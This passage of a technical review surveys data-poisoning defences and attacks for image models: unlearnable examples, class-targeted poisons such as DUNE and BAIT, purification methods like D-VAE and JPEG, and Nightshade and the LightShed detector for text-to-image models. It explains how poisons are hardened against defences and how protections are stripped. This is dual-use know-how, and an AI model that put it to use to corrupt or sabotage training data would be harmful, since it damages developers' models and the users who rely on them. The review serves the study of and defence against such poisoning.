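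Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed orthogonal projection in their 2023 study of unlearnable datasets. It exploits the fact that a linear model can learn many poisons more easily than it can learn pictures:

1. Fit a linear model to the poisoned images, which gives one set of pixel weights per class.
2. Convert these weights into perpendicular directions of unit length, stored as the columns of a matrix $Q$.
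3. Remove those directions from every image: $x' = x - QQ^\top x$.
4. Train the network on the results.

On CIFAR-10, the method removes ten of the 3,072 directions in which an image can vary, and it needs no outside data. It works well when a few directions capture the poison, as with a single altered pixel per class, but much less well when each image has its own noise.

### Purification with generative models

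In AVATAR, the developer adds enough random noise to each picture to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and reconstruct the picture.

The CIFAR-10 comparison in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. A scraper who had those images could train a classifier on them directly. The test therefore shows what purification can do with an ideal generator, while a scraper would have to use one trained on other images.

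Yu and colleagues wanted a purifier that could learn from the poisoned images alone. Their method, D-VAE, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short, noisy code $z$ and reconstructs the image from it. A second decoder tries to predict the perturbation, with the help of a set of numbers that it learns for each class. Training minimises

$$\sum_x \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|(x-\hat{x})-\hat{p}\|^2 + \lambda\max\big(\mathrm{KL}(z),\,\kappa\big)$$

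Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted perturbation. $\mathrm{KL}(z)$ measures how far the code departs from plain Gaussian noise, and penalizing it limits how much information the code can carry. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, and $\kappa$ is the level below which the penalty stops falling.

Purification has two stages. In the first, the developer trains the autoencoder with a low $\kappa$, which makes the reconstructions poor and leaves most of the perturbation in $x-\hat{x}$. The developer then subtracts the predicted perturbation from each image. In the second stage, the developer trains a new autoencoder on the resulting images with a higher $\kappa$, subtracts its predicted perturbation, and passes the images through it once more. The final reconstructions become the training set.

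Yu and colleagues explain why the bottleneck favours natural content over poison by considering a single feature whose mean is $+\delta$ in one class and $-\delta$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. After rescaling to unit variance, the feature's divergence from a standard normal distribution lies between $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2$ and $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+r^2)$, where $r=\delta/\sigma$. A weak cue with $r=0.1$ has a divergence of at most 0.005, while a nearly perfect cue with $r=10$ has a divergence of at least 1.6. A tight limit on divergence therefore distorts the most predictive features first, and a poison's features are usually more predictive than natural ones. The limit would also distort any natural feature that predicted the class equally well.

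Yu and colleagues acknowledge that D-VAE can't separate out class-targeted poisons as it does most others. Subtraction contributes little against these poisons, and D-VAE in effect defends against them through lossy compression. In the ablation, the full method reached 90.48% accuracy on class-targeted poisons, compared with 90.97% without the first stage and 23.02% without the final reconstruction.

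### Results against class-targeted poisons

Several groups, including Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, have tested these defences on class-targeted poisons. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column, from Yu and colleagues, shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when the training data is unpoisoned.

| Defence | Qin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | Clean images |
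|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 11.01 | 21.50 | 20.99 | – | 92.74 |
| Orthogonal projection | – | 53.46 | 46.35 | – | 86.78 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.75 | 80.18 | – | – | 88.95 |
| UEraser | 79.05 | 55.84 | 66.46 | 88.39 | 92.27 |
| JPEG | 84.08 | 84.99 | 81.32 | – | 85.47 |
| Diffusion purification | 87.75 | 89.13 | 86.33 | – | 89.61 |
| D-VAE | – | 90.48 | – | – | 93.29 |

Wang and colleagues used ECLIPSE, another diffusion method, instead of AVATAR. Their copies of the poisons were also weak, since accuracy without any defence was 31.41%.

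In Yu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression and diffusion purification removed nearly all of the poison's effect, leaving accuracy within half a point of what the same treatment gives on clean images. The remaining loss comes from the treatment itself, and for JPEG it is about 9 points. D-VAE left more of the poison's effect, nearly 3 points, but damaged the images so little that it still gave the highest accuracy.

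UEraser's results range from 56% to 88%. Training length may explain much of this spread, because a network needs longer to learn from hard, heavily altered images. Yu and colleagues' standard recipe runs for 60 epochs and Wang and colleagues' runs for 80, while the two groups with higher scores trained for 200.

Several defences work better than adversarial training against this type of poison. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training reached 79.92%, four points less than JPEG compression.

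### Results against MI-UE

The 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues leaves out class-targeted poisons but includes MI-UE, the poison that did the most damage under adversarial training. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean images | MI-UE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 82.71 | 81.35 | 1.36 |
| AVATAR | 89.15 | 86.18 | 2.97 |
| LE (also diffusion-based) | 92.32 | 84.30 | 8.02 |
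| D-VAE | 93.29 | 84.86 | 8.43 |
| UEraser | 93.28 | 67.14 | 26.14 |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82 | 19.29 | 69.53 |
| Mixup | 95.83 | 10.78 | 85.05 |

Compression removes almost all of the poison's effect, while adversarial training at 8/255 only reduces it, to 70.56%. Zhu and colleagues concede that getting past such defences remains a challenge and suggest that the weakness may be intrinsic to unlearnable examples. They also note that these defences lower accuracy on clean data.

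Orthogonal projection fails against MI-UE even though a linear model fits MI-UE's noise almost perfectly, which is supposed to be the condition for projection to work. Projection removes only the ten directions that one linear model used. If the noise also predicts the class in many other directions, the network can still learn from those. Projection also failed against robust error-minimising noise, with 29.61%, but reached 71.70% on ordinary error-minimising noise.

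Four of the figures Zhu and colleagues report for D-VAE, including the one for clean images, match those in Yu and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place. They probably come from that paper, so D-VAE's result for MI-UE may come from a different training recipe than the figures reported alongside it.

The JPEG quality setting made only a modest difference. Zhu and colleagues tried seven qualities from 6 to 30, where higher numbers preserve more detail. Accuracy on MI-UE rose from 77.55% at quality 6 to 85.26% at quality 20, then fell to 84.99% at quality 30. Accuracy on clean images kept rising, to 88.17%, so some of the poison was evidently surviving compression at quality 30.

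### Poisons designed to survive

A poisoner who expects JPEG compression can account for it when crafting the perturbations. JPEG's rounding step makes this harder because it has no useful gradient, since a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The poisoner can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation and then use PGD to search for perturbations that still work after compression.

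*Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested adaptive poisons in 2023 and found them inadequate. Later results are more favourable to the poisoner. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that JPEG compression raised accuracy by an average of 38% across its own poison and three others. It then made its poison considerably more resistant by crafting it with a differentiable version of JPEG.

*When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports near-chance accuracy for its poison at most JPEG qualities, with some recovery at quality 10, where the compression visibly damages the pictures. Liu and colleagues found that the perturbations they crafted with a linear classifier also held up well at qualities from 90 to 10. They suggest that linear separability makes a poison robust, but JPEG compression defeats MI-UE even though a linear model separates its images almost perfectly. The pattern's position in the frequency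 range is probably more important.

*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) pursues that idea by spreading the perturbation over all frequencies, so that a filter can't remove it without also removing the picture. The paper retested its poison against D-VAE, orthogonal projection and a third specialised defence. Under all three, models trained on its poison had lower accuracy than models trained on any rival poison.

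Of these poisons, Wang and colleagues' DUNE is the most relevant to consistent bias because one of its two parts is a class-targeted attack. This part uses PGD against five networks at once to push each image toward the class three places after its own in the class list, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The other part shifts each colour channel by an amount that is the same for every image in a class. A gradient-free search chooses these three amounts so that they also push the class toward its target.

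Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise, one crafting network | 28.59 | 18.68 | 80.66 | 78.91 |
| Colour shift, one crafting network | 32.41 | 70.93 | 47.25 | 42.47 |
| Both, one crafting network | 26.28 | 17.99 | 42.54 | 40.70 |
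| Both, five crafting networks | 12.54 | 11.85 | 31.18 | 24.41 |

Combining adversarial noise with a colour shift helps the poison survive both JPEG compression, which removes the fine noise but keeps the overall tint, and greyscale conversion, which removes much of the tint but keeps the noise. Using five crafting networks strengthens the combination but does not protect the noise from JPEG, which still restored accuracy to 80.65% when the poison had no colour shift.

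So DUNE's resistance to JPEG comes from the tint, not from the consistently biased adversarial noise. Wang and colleagues limit the tint with three measures of visual similarity instead of the usual 8/255 budget, so DUNE can change the pictures more than the poisons it outperforms.

In the main comparison, ECLIPSE was the most successful of seven defences against DUNE, with 57.49%. JPEG reached 28.88%, UEraser 19.55% and orthogonal projection 12.81%. The tests did not include D-VAE.

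Wang and colleagues also considered defenders who know how DUNE works. Adding random noise and random colour shifts to the images kept accuracy below 30%. A much simpler defence, which rescales each colour channel separately within each image and then applies JPEG compression, raised accuracy to 67.97% on ResNet-18. The rescaling should cancel a uniform tint. This accuracy is well short of the 81% the same defence reached on ordinary class-targeted poisons, but it is higher than any of the seven standard defences achieved against DUNE, and the method requires almost no computation. Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence of robustness, since DUNE still did better than its rivals, but it also shows that a simple defence can substantially weaken the protection DUNE gives to photographs.

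### A defence that adapts to the poison

Dang and colleagues argue that a short, fixed list of transformations gives data owners an easy target. Their defence, GAA, learns which transformations to use from a list of up to 18:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images until it relies on the poison, then freeze it.
2. Use gradients to find sequences of transformations that raise this network's loss as much as possible, with a penalty for changing the picture's content too much.
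3. Train the final network on images transformed in these ways, following UEraser's schedule.

The reasoning in step 2 is that a transformation which suddenly makes the frozen network fail has probably broken the pattern it relied on.

With ResNet-18, UEraser's fixed list of transformations beat GAA on all six poisons tested. On error-minimising noise, accuracy was 83.88% with UEraser, 80.0% with GAA and 77.29% with transformations drawn at random from GAA's larger list. GAA does less harm when the data are clean, with 95.57% accuracy compared with 91.93% for UEraser.

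Dang and colleagues learned the transformations from error-minimising noise and reused them on the other poisons. On autoregressive noise, accuracy was only 22.10%, less than half of what randomly chosen transformations achieved. Repeating the search for one of the other poisons raised accuracy on it from 54.95% to 85.88%, so GAA needs a new search for each kind of poison.

The published figures for class-targeted poisons, 80.0% for GAA and 77.29% for random choices, are identical to those for error-minimising noise. The random-choice figures for the two poisons also match on MobileNetV2, at 76.78%. These matches suggest a copying error, so GAA's performance against class-targeted poisons is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

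Dang and colleagues argue that GAA should withstand a poisoner who knows about it, because if the poisoner makes the pattern immune to some transformations, the gradients for those will vanish and the search will concentrate on the rest. This argument is reasonable as long as some transformation on the list still works. But a poisoner could use the same differentiable transformations to harden the perturbation against the whole list at once, and they leave testing this for future work.

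### Informed poisoners and larger images

No fixed treatment looks safe against a poisoner who knows the defence. JPEG compression fails against DUNE, and UEraser and orthogonal projection struggle with MI-UE, which was not designed to defeat either. Diffusion purification and D-VAE have held up best, but they have been tested against fewer poisons designed to defeat them.

However, the defender benefits from acting after the poison is finished, and can try several treatments and combinations and keep whichever scores best on trusted images. DUNE did well against each standard defence but noticeably worse when the defender combined two simple steps with DUNE's design in mind. On CIFAR-10, the defender seems to have the advantage against class-targeted poisons that stay within 8/255, though the better treatments still lose 4 to 10 points of accuracy.

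Results on larger images are too inconsistent to support the same conclusion. Three groups tested defences against error-minimising noise on 100-class subsets of ImageNet:

| Defence | Qin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (for Yu and colleagues, the best of three compressions) | 31.73% | 72.44% | 41.12% |
| UEraser | 44.07% | 3.82% | 53.40% |

Wang and colleagues used only 200 images per class, which would lower every score. But a difference that lowers every score does not explain why UEraser nearly restores a usable model in one study and does nothing in another.

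Only Yu and colleagues report results for class-targeted poisons on such a subset. Accuracy was 12.56% with no defence, 71.38% with UEraser, 73.24% with the best compression and 76.56% with D-VAE. These figures are encouraging, but the same table's compression results for two other poisons, 58.13% and 53.06%, are identical to those for the same poisons on CIFAR-100. These two values lower the average for compression, so D-VAE's claimed improvement from 64% to 75% on ImageNet is doubtful.

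Results may also differ for larger images. A CIFAR-10 picture contains only 16 JPEG blocks, so coarse rounding damages the object as well as the poison. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 784 blocks, and an object's outline can survive much heavier compression. However, a larger picture can also hold smooth patterns that JPEG preserves, which helps the poisoner. None of these groups tested the defences on the full ImageNet, where adversarial training is least attractive.

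## Evidence from partly poisoned data, pretrained models and public tools

Poisoned images do much less harm when the victim also has some clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on poisons reaches about 6% accuracy, but replacing a tenth of them with clean images raises that to 85%. Many poisons also lose much of their effect when the victim starts from a network pretrained on other images.

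### Mixtures of clean and poisoned images

A scraper may hold unprotected pictures, collected before the protection began or from another site. To test this, Fowl and colleagues poisoned only part of each training set, with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they trained networks on the clean part alone. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. Training on the full clean sets gave 94.56% on CIFAR-10 and 66.56% on ImageNet.

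| Share poisoned | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

A likely reason for the recovery is that clean pictures make the false cue unreliable. Suppose the poisoned dog pictures carry faint cat features. Clean cat pictures have the same features but are labeled "cat", so a network trained on both has to use the visible animal to tell them apart.

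When poisoned pictures are mixed with clean ones, the harm therefore comes mostly from having fewer clean pictures to learn from. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, using a perfect detector to remove the poisoned pictures would raise accuracy from 92.20% to 92.48%. With 90% poisoned, it would lower accuracy by 3 points, because the network still learns something from the altered pictures. The largest gain from perfect detection in the table is 1.6 points, on the half-poisoned ImageNet.

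Repairing the pictures could help far more. Completely removing the perturbations from the 90% poisoned sets would raise accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet. Real treatments would recover less because they also damage the pictures. Tao and colleagues made a similar point when they called filtering out correctly labelled examples wasteful.

These poisons were apparently untargeted, since Fowl and colleagues mark the class-targeted ones in their other results. Some poisons also do more harm in a mixed dataset than just wasting the poisoned examples. Perfect detection would raise accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 when half of it is poisoned with Zhang, Sun and colleagues' Bayes-error method.

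Wang, Wang and Wang ran the same kind of test with ADVIN under adversarial training. The table again gives percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Share poisoned | Clean accuracy, clean part alone | Clean accuracy, with ADVIN | Robust accuracy, clean part alone | Robust accuracy, with ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.05 | 84.69 | 49.51 | 51.64 |
| 40% | 82.61 | 84.25 | 46.67 | 48.68 |
| 60% | 79.03 | 82.57 | 42.64 | 44.47 |
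| 80% | 73.98 | 80.57 | 35.15 | 37.92 |
| 100% | – | 56.52 | – | 0.57 |

Making a fifth of the images clean raised clean accuracy from 56.52% to 80.57% and robust accuracy from almost zero to 37.92%. In every mixture, the network did better on both measures with the poisoned images than without them, so filtering out all the poisons would have lowered both accuracies. An adversarially trained network seems able to learn from the visible content of ADVIN images once some clean images keep it from relying on the cue.

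Tao and colleagues kept a fully poisoned set of house numbers (SVHN) and added clean images from the dataset's large supply of extra training images. Under standard training, clean accuracy rose with the number of added images. Adversarial training could benefit too, so they recommend combining it with added clean images. They did not compare these networks with ones trained only on the added images, so the improvement may come from the clean images alone.

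### Face recognition

Someone who protects their own photographs controls a tiny share of a scraper's dataset, but in face recognition each person is a class, so they may control every picture in their class. This makes partial control much more effective in face recognition than the mixtures above suggest.

Fowl and colleagues tested the attack on WebFace, a collection of face photographs. They altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, using an existing face-recognition network to craft perturbations that pushed each person's pictures toward another identity, with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%. With error-minimising noise, it fell only to 16%. The scraper's other pictures were clean but showed other people, so the network could not learn the protected faces from them.

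Wang, Wang and Wang took the ten people with the most pictures in WebFace, with 5,338 images for training and 1,340 for testing, and poisoned all ten classes. Standard training on ADVIN images reached 27.46% accuracy, compared with 89.18% for training on clean images. The attack was less effective than on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 13.12%, even though the budget of 32/255 was four times the one Fowl and colleagues used on faces.

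In both experiments the poisoner altered every training picture of the protected people. In practice, old photographs and pictures posted by friends may be unprotected. The mixture results suggest that even a modest number of these could undo much of the effect, but neither experiment measured how many it would take.

### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Many developers fine-tune a network instead of training one from scratch. They take a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own pictures. The network starts with useful detectors for shapes and textures, so a perturbation is no longer so much easier to learn than the picture itself.

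*When Priors Backfire* measured how much protection this removes. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is BAIT, the paper's own poison for pretrained models.

| Training images | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 |
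| TUE (designed to transfer between training methods) | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| GUE (crafted as a game between protector and scraper) | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

On this network, TUE lost nearly all its effect, while GUE kept most of it. GUE was not as successful against a pretrained ResNet-50, which reached 71.42% accuracy. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time. Accuracy on the poisoned data fell at each stage, which is good evidence that the pretrained weights caused the recovery.

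The comparison has some weaknesses. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 84.10% on clean images, about 10 points less than other groups get by training from scratch, so the fine-tuning recipe was not strong. The from-scratch figure for error-minimising noise is identical to the one Huang and colleagues published for noise shared by a whole class, and may come from their paper. More importantly for consistent bias, the comparison leaves out class-targeted adversarial poisons.

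Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested how freezing different pretrained layers changes the effect of poisoning. They divided ResNet-18 into four blocks and kept the weights of some fixed during fine-tuning. With autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 12.41% when the last two blocks were frozen and 79.27% when the first two were. Clean images gave 90.54% with the first two blocks frozen. Error-minimising noise followed the same pattern, with accuracies of 43.15% and 64.93%.

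Their explanation is that the early layers of a pretrained network respond to patterns found in natural images and pass on little else. A scraper can therefore freeze these layers as a defence, which also saves computation. Perturbations that contain natural features of another class might get through these layers more easily than autoregressive noise. If so, consistently biased poisons would keep more of their effect, but the comparison of frozen layers doesn't include them.

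The results are less clear when no layers are frozen. Wang, Ni and colleagues give 18.47% for error-minimising noise, far below the 61.82% in *When Priors Backfire*. However, they describe the column with this figure both as full training with no frozen layers and as training from scratch. If they trained from scratch, the two papers don't conflict.

### How BAIT works

The poisoner can respond by using a pretrained crafting model too. *When Priors Backfire* rebuilt three older poisons this way. Two changed little, with error-minimising noise going from 61.82% to 59.84% and TUE from 82.72% to 82.65%, but the robust noise became more effective, going from 74.46% to 56.08%. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that perturbations made for one set of pretrained weights can restore some protection, but transfer poorly to a victim that starts from different weights.

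BAIT changes the objective as well. It gives each class one pattern, $\delta^j$ for class $j$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\, y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\, y^i)\big]$$

Here $x^i$ is a picture of class $i$, and $j$ is a different class. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Copy the pretrained crafting model and train the copy for one step on pictures that carry their own class's pattern and correct label.
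2. Add the "cat" pattern to pictures of other classes, such as ships, and adjust the pattern so that the copy answers "cat". Do the same for the other patterns.
3. Train the crafting model itself for one step with the new patterns.

For step 2, the method first chooses each picture's most likely wrong class according to the network, then random classes, and finally the least likely class. The victim's accuracy was 23.68% with only the first stage and 14.40% with all three.

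BAIT ("Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets") uses incorrect targets only while the poisoner is crafting the patterns. In the released dataset, every cat carries the "cat" pattern and the label "cat", so the perturbation points toward the correct class. BAIT is therefore closer to Tao and colleagues' P4 than to a class-targeted poison, although its name suggests consistent bias. It adds the requirement that the pattern should outweigh whatever the picture shows.

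BAIT's protection varies with the task. Across four ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks, it held accuracy to between 14.40% and 22.14% on CIFAR-10 and between 20.77% and 28.02% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results were far below the 56% to 64% reached with clean images, but still more than twenty times chance. Patterns made on CIFAR-10 also worked on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. There, a victim model pretrained on 100 other ImageNet classes reached 24.22% accuracy with BAIT, compared with 37.72% to 59.44% with older poisons.

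The protection also held under other changes to the victim's training method, except heavy JPEG compression. Four networks trained from scratch had accuracies within 0.2 points of chance on CIFAR-10. With a pretrained victim, Cutout and CutMix made almost no difference, and Mixup raised accuracy only to 21.08%. After JPEG compression at quality 10, however, the victim reached 68.08%, within 6 points of the accuracy from clean images compressed the same way. The tests did not include averaging, to which patterns shared by a whole class are known to be vulnerable.

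### Nightshade and text-to-image models

The best-known public tool that uses a related bias is Nightshade, from the University of Chicago. It targets text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to generate new ones from written prompts. Scientific American traces Nightshade's origin to 2022, when artists wrote to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, two computer scientists at the university. The pair had built Fawkes, which protects photographs from face recognition, and the artists asked whether it could stop image generators from copying their styles. It could not, so the researchers began work on Glaze, which disguises an artist's style, and on Nightshade.

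Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe an attack on one concept at a time. To poison "dog", the attacker chooses a wrong concept, such as "cat", and generates pictures of cats to serve as anchors. The attacker then perturbs each dog picture $x$ so that a feature extractor $F$ gives it nearly the same features as an anchor $x_a$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\|F(x+\delta) - F(x_a)\big\| \quad \text{with the visible change kept small}$$

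As in a class-targeted poison, the changes push all the altered pictures of one concept toward the same wrong concept. A dog picture altered toward "cat" still looks like a dog and keeps its correct caption, "dog", but a model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

Shan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned samples per concept, equal to roughly 2% of the clean data for that concept, whereas in the classifier mixtures, training still produced a usable model when poisons made up 90% of the data.

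Part of the reason may be that a classifier takes the picture as input, so it can handle clean and perturbed pictures differently. A text-to-image model starts from the caption, and clean and poisoned pictures of dogs can have the same caption. Shared captions alone would not let 2% of the data outweigh the rest, but the poisoned pictures all pull the model toward similar anchors, while ordinary pictures of dogs vary a great deal. Success is also measured differently, since Nightshade needs to spoil only one concept, while a classifier's clean accuracy is an average over all its classes.

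Shan and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisons by their high loss. The filter caught 47% of them, and 73% of the samples it flagged were poisons. Removing the flagged samples lowered the attack's success by less than 5%, because the attack needs so few poisons. If an attacker supplied 300, the filter would miss 159, more than enough to corrupt the concept.

A Nightshade image has features that contradict its caption, so high loss is some evidence that an image-caption pair is poisoned. But captions from the web are often wrong or vague, so many harmless pairs probably have high loss too.

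### LightShed

A filter built for a particular tool does far better than one that looks for high loss. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download Nightshade and use it to make as many poisoned pictures as they like. Their detector learns what the tool's perturbations look like. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper on such tools, explains the procedure:

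1. Train an autoencoder on protected pictures, so that it suppresses the content and outputs only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$.
2. Run it on a suspect picture and compute the entropy of the output, a measure of how varied its values are.
3. Flag the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. Subtract the output to get a cleaned picture, $x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$.

In tests on Nightshade, the detector flagged 99.98% of the protected pictures and none of the unprotected ones. Detection is much more useful here than in the classifier mixtures, because a small number of Nightshade pictures can do serious damage, and a developer who discards them loses hardly any data.

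Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise perturbations from several tools, including Glaze. This probably works because the perturbations have a regular structure, which a poison needs for a network to learn it. Nobody seems to have trained such a detector on class-targeted poisons, but a developer with clean pictures could make the training examples by running PGD on them.

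A scraper may not need a special detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used ordinary image-generation models and a simple text prompt to remove the perturbations of six protection schemes. Across eight case studies, this method worked better than attacks designed to defeat those protections.

The tools' developers can respond with new versions. According to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 is now available. But an update can't protect a picture that a scraper has already copied. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk.

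### Effects on deployed models

Shan and colleagues counted 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, and LightShed's project page gives a combined total of over 8.8 million for Glaze and Nightshade. These downloads are good evidence that people use the tools, but they don't show that anyone posted a protected picture, that a scraper collected it, or that it survived the developer's filters and reached a training run. The tools also don't affect pictures that developers have already collected, as Shan confirmed in an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023).

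There appears to be no public record of Nightshade damaging a deployed model, or of consistently biased adversarial examples damaging a deployed image classifier. All the results on Nightshade's strength come from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves, with a known number of poisoned samples. LightShed's results also come from the laboratory, so they don't show that any company has removed Nightshade from its data.

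Zhang and colleagues surveyed protective perturbations and found that evidence beyond controlled benchmarks "remains scarce". They rated 48 methods for preventing unauthorised training by how close each had come to practical use. Only three, including Glaze, had been evaluated outside their developers' own systems, and none of the 48 had a record of sustained operation. The survey lists only a proposed application for each of Nightshade, BAIT and the poisons of Fowl and colleagues.

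The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. A company that found poisoned pictures in its training data would have little reason to announce it, and users who got a strange picture of a dog would probably blame the model. Nightshade could also succeed without damaging anything, if the risk persuaded companies to license pictures instead of scraping them. Shan told The Markup that this incentive was part of the purpose, but there is also no evidence that it has changed any company's behaviour.

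To show that poisoning has damaged a deployed model, an investigator would need to find a model that confuses two particular concepts, find pictures in its training data that push one concept toward the other, and show that a version trained without those pictures does not make the mistake. Outsiders can attempt the first step using only prompts. The other two steps require the training data and the money to retrain the model, which usually only the developer has.
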